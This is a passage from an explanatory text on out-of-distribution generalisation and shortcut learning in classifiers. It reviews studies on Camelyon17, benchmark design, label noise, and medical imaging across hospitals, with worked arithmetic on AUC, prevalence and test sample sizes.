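Miller and colleagues found an exception in Camelyon17, a set of small images of lymph node and breast cancer tissue in which a model must detect tumours. The new images came from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% i.i.d. accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new images. The spread remained after the researchers averaged ten runs of each model, so random seeds can't fully explain it.

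Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that models with higher i.i.d. accuracy can do worse on data from a different distribution. They took ten copies of DenseNet-121 that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. In nearly all cases, the versions with slightly higher i.i.d. accuracy did worse at the new hospital.

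The differences in i.i.d. accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers with an extra loss that encouraged each one to use different features, which produced a wider range of i.i.d. accuracy. As i.i.d. accuracy increased across these classifiers, o.o.d. accuracy first rose and then fell. This suggests that beyond some point the classifiers gained i.i.d. accuracy from features that worked only at the original hospitals.

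Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten copies and kept only the versions trained for ten epochs, the points formed a vertical line instead of the falling pattern. Studies that keep only the models with the best validation scores can miss it too, because they discard the models needed to see it.

The researchers found inverse relationships on four of five other datasets, to different extents. On Waterbirds, there was a clear trade-off between choosing the epoch with the best i.i.d. accuracy and the one with the best o.o.d. accuracy. They say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since methods that use extra knowledge about the task have beaten both the researchers' best i.i.d. result and their best o.o.d. result on Camelyon17.

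Teney and colleagues' explanation resembles the combined rule in the bird example. They prove for a linear model that using an additional spurious feature can lower the loss on the training distribution and raise it on new data. They also suggest that the size of the shift between the two determines how their accuracies are related. With a small shift, both accuracies rise together. With a larger one, the relationship may disappear or reverse, and with an extreme one, every model may fail. They call this ordering informal.

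### Wrong labels and the choice of test images

Wrong training labels can also make o.o.d. accuracy fall as i.i.d. accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. With correct labels, i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy still rose together, even though the networks could use region as a shortcut. The researchers then added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher i.i.d. accuracy had lower o.o.d. accuracy. Among networks that did not fit them all, for instance because training stopped early, the relationship was still positive but weaker.

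To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use features unrelated to the task. The more of these features it uses, the more a distribution shift can disturb its answers. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, adding training data raised accuracy on new data from the same distribution but lowered accuracy on data from a different one. The share of wrong labels was fixed, so a larger dataset had more of them to memorise.

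A noise level of 0.5 is extreme, and the relationship stayed positive in a separate test with coloured digits when there was little noise. Still, an engineer who knows that some labels are wrong should be wary of a training curve that reaches 100%.

Two publications from 2025 argue that standard tests make the line look more reassuring than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks where the line appears omit harmful shifts in spurious correlations. If the waterbirds in new photographs still have water behind them, a network that relies on the water won't lose accuracy. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Salaudeen says that researchers tend to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy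 in use.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line can also result from pooling different kinds of new images. Suppose 5% of the original bird photographs and 10% of the new ones are conflict images, and compare two networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreeing images | 90% | 97% |
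| Accuracy on conflict images | 60% | 30% |
| i.i.d. accuracy | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| o.o.d. accuracy, all new images | 87% | 90.3% |

Network B is more accurate than network A on both full test sets, so the two points lie on a rising line. But network B is right only half as often as network A on the conflict images.

The researchers developed a method called OODSelect to search common benchmarks for such groups of images, and they found groups where the line does not hold. A search through many images may turn up some that break the pattern by chance. But the paper reports that the images in these groups are related in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

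### A perfect line without the intended feature

The line describes how the scores of different models are related. It doesn't identify the features that any of them use.

Imagine a group of networks that ignore the bird completely and differ only in how well they recognise the background. A network that recognises a share *r* of backgrounds gives the opposite answer on the rest. If the background matches the label in 95% of the original images and 85% of the new ones, its accuracies are

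i.i.d. accuracy = 0.95 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r)

o.o.d. accuracy = 0.85 × r + 0.15 × (1 − r)

When *r* is 80%, i.i.d. accuracy is 77% and accuracy on the new images is 71%. These rise to 86% and 78% when *r* is 90%, and to 95% and 85% when *r* is 100%. The points lie exactly on a straight line on ordinary axes, and networks with higher i.i.d. accuracy are also more accurate on the new images, even though none of them has learned anything about birds.

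Success on several o.o.d. tests is also weaker evidence than it seems if all the scores depend on the same general ability. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore measures the correlation between a language model's results on two o.o.d. tests after controlling for its in-domain performance. Without this control, the correlation would mostly reflect the tendency of models that do better in-domain to do better elsewhere too.

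### When performance drops at a new hospital

A drop in performance on data from a new hospital suggests that the network learned a shortcut, but it could also be because the hospital has different patients, defines the disease differently, or sees it more or less often.

Some performance measures can fall simply because a disease is less common in the new data. Suppose a network catches 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 70% of healthy ones at both of two hospitals. If half the patients at the first hospital are sick, the network's accuracy there is 80%, and 75% of its positive answers are right. If only 10% are sick at the second hospital, its accuracy is 72%, and only 25% of its positive answers are right. Its AUC doesn't change, because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence.

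AUC does depend on how difficult the cases are. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained networks to detect five conditions on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital or from Stanford, and tested them on both collections:

| Training images | AUC, Boston images | AUC, Stanford images |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Stanford | 0.77 | 0.79 |

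The Boston network's score drops by 0.12 at Stanford. The network trained at Stanford reaches only 0.79 on the same images, so about half the drop may be because these images are harder or their labels less reliable. The Stanford network's score drops by only 0.02 in Boston, but it is 0.08 below that of the network trained there, so a small drop doesn't establish that a network generalises well. Comparing a network with one trained locally is therefore more informative than comparing its own scores at the two sites, although the local network may score higher partly because it uses local shortcuts.

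A drop can also come from how researchers happened to divide the data. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) studied a DenseNet-121 that detected COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.76 on its original test set. On 5,893 other patients from the same institution, its AUC was 0.67. In earlier work, the researchers had examined age, sex, vaccination, disease severity, equipment and dates, and none explained the difference.

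They then trained the network on 200 new selections of the original training and validation patients. The AUC averaged 0.71 on the original test set (range 0.66 to 0.73) and 0.66 on the other patients. The gap was more than 40% smaller than before, and the researchers suggest that the first division of the data may have been lucky. However, they drew patients with replacement, so each selection probably contained only about 63% of the distinct patients available, which could also have lowered the scores. The remaining gap of 0.05 was statistically significant, and its cause is unknown.

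DeGrave and colleagues provide stronger evidence of shortcuts in their COVID-19 study because they checked other explanations, including different labels, and then changed the suspected cues directly.

### When performance holds up

If performance doesn't drop at a new hospital, the network may have learned the intended feature, or the shortcut may also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray's projection (the direction of the beam through the chest) across different collections. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over from one collection to another.

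Projection can be a useful shortcut because staff often take bedside X-rays of very ill patients from front to back. Suppose that at two hospitals, 80% of patients with a disease and 30% of those without it have front-to-back images. A program that ranks patients only by projection has an AUC of

½ × (0.80 + 0.70) = 0.75

at both hospitals. An external test would find no drop at all, although the program never looks at the lungs. Comparing only patients with the same projection would expose it, because its AUC would then be 0.5.

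The shortcut may be acceptable if the designers care only about ranking patients at hospitals with the same practices. It would become a problem if a hospital started using portable machines for everyone.

### Estimating the drop without external data

External images are often hard to obtain. Ong Ly and colleagues therefore proposed a way to predict external performance from the original data. They randomly rearrange all the pixels in each image, with a new arrangement in every epoch, and train a second network on the result. This destroys the shapes of the heart and lungs but preserves how many pixels have each brightness. Any performance above chance must come from that distribution of brightness, which often depends on the scanner and its settings. The estimate is

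estimated external AUC = ordinary AUC − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5

For the Boston X-rays, the ordinary AUC is 0.85 and the shuffled AUC is 0.63, so the estimate is about 0.72.

The researchers tested the method on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients, including CT scans, recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs), lung sounds and written hospital notes. They shuffled the sounds and ECGs in time, and shuffled the words and letters in the notes. The estimates below are the published ones, which sometimes differ from the formula's result by 0.01 because of rounding.

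| Data | Ordinary AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays, tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stanford X-rays, tested in Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
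| Hospital notes, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the ordinary AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that average, and the estimate's typical error, ignoring direction, was about 0.05. Guessing 0.68 for every dataset would have given an average error of about 0.06, though one could only have chosen that number after seeing the external results. So the method clearly corrects the general tendency of internal tests to overstate performance, but it is less clear how well it distinguishes datasets with large drops from those with small ones.

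Its largest miss was on the ECGs, probably because shuffling them can leave a real sign of disease in the data. Shuffling destroys the shape of the waves but keeps the voltages, and one of the two conditions in that test was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can produce taller waves. The results fit this explanation. Networks trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled external data, but 0.60 for the ECGs.

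Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that the method will also miss a shortcut that depends on structure without changing the distribution of brightness. Like a background-only test, it trains a separate network. The shuffled network shows how much information brightness provides, but the formula assumes that the ordinary network relies on brightness to the same extent.

Combining data from two hospitals did not reliably help. A network trained on both Boston and Stanford images had an AUC of 0.77 on the NIH X-rays, compared with 0.76 for either collection alone. Adding NIH images to the Boston ones lowered the AUC at Stanford from 0.73 to 0.69. But the researchers cite a COVID-19 study that used data from 20 hospitals. Its model had an AUC above 0.92 and generalised well to independent sites, so combining data from many hospitals may help more than combining data from two.

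### Designing a better test

Geirhos and colleagues want an out-of-distribution test to use images that differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer and are difficult for most current models.

People can't always see whether the first condition holds. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the old images from the new ones. If it succeeds, the two sets differ, but the difference may have nothing to do with the shortcut.

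The second condition is harder to meet in medicine than with photographs of animals. If the labels come from laboratory tests, a network that classifies an infected patient's normal-looking X-ray as normal is scored as wrong, even though it read the image correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues include the third condition because time and resources are limited and researchers would learn little from many possible tests. But if researchers select images because models fail on them, the result can't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. A test that seems difficult can also contain shortcuts. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning in language, was designed to avoid them, but when language models began to do suspiciously well, researchers found unintended shortcuts in it.

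An external test can meet all three conditions and still fail to reveal a shortcut such as projection, because projection may relate to the disease in the same way in the new data.

### How many conflict images are enough?

Conflict images can be rare, but a small number of them is enough to detect a large difference in accuracy. In the bird example, the rule based on the animal was right on 95% of conflict images, while the rule that combined both cues was right on about half.

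Suppose an engineer has ten independent conflict images and decides that a network passes if it gets at least eight right. For a network with 50% accuracy, all 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong answers are equally likely, and 56 of them contain at least eight right answers. The network therefore has a 5.5% chance of passing by luck. The same kind of calculation gives these results:

| Conflict images | Needed to pass | 50% network passes | 95% network fails |
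|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Twenty conflict images are enough to keep both kinds of error below 1%. If 5% of the available photographs are conflict images, the engineer would have to search about 400 photographs to find twenty. If only one in a thousand is, they would have to search about 20,000. The original COVID-19 dataset had none, so someone would have to create them or collect them elsewhere.

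Detecting smaller differences requires far more images. To distinguish 95% from 90% accuracy with about a 1% chance of error either way, the engineer would need roughly 600 conflict images. Twenty could show that a network depends heavily on the background, but would be too few to reliably detect a drop in accuracy of five percentage points.

These numbers hold only if the images are independent. A network may be right about every picture in a burst from one camera trap or wrong about all of them, and the same is true of several tissue samples from one slide. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of such similarity by replacing varied CIFAR-10 images with altered copies of a few originals. The o.o.d. accuracy varied much more when they did this to the test images than when they did it to the training images. Twenty nearly identical X-rays of one patient may therefore provide little more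 evidence than a single X-ray about how the network will perform on other patients.
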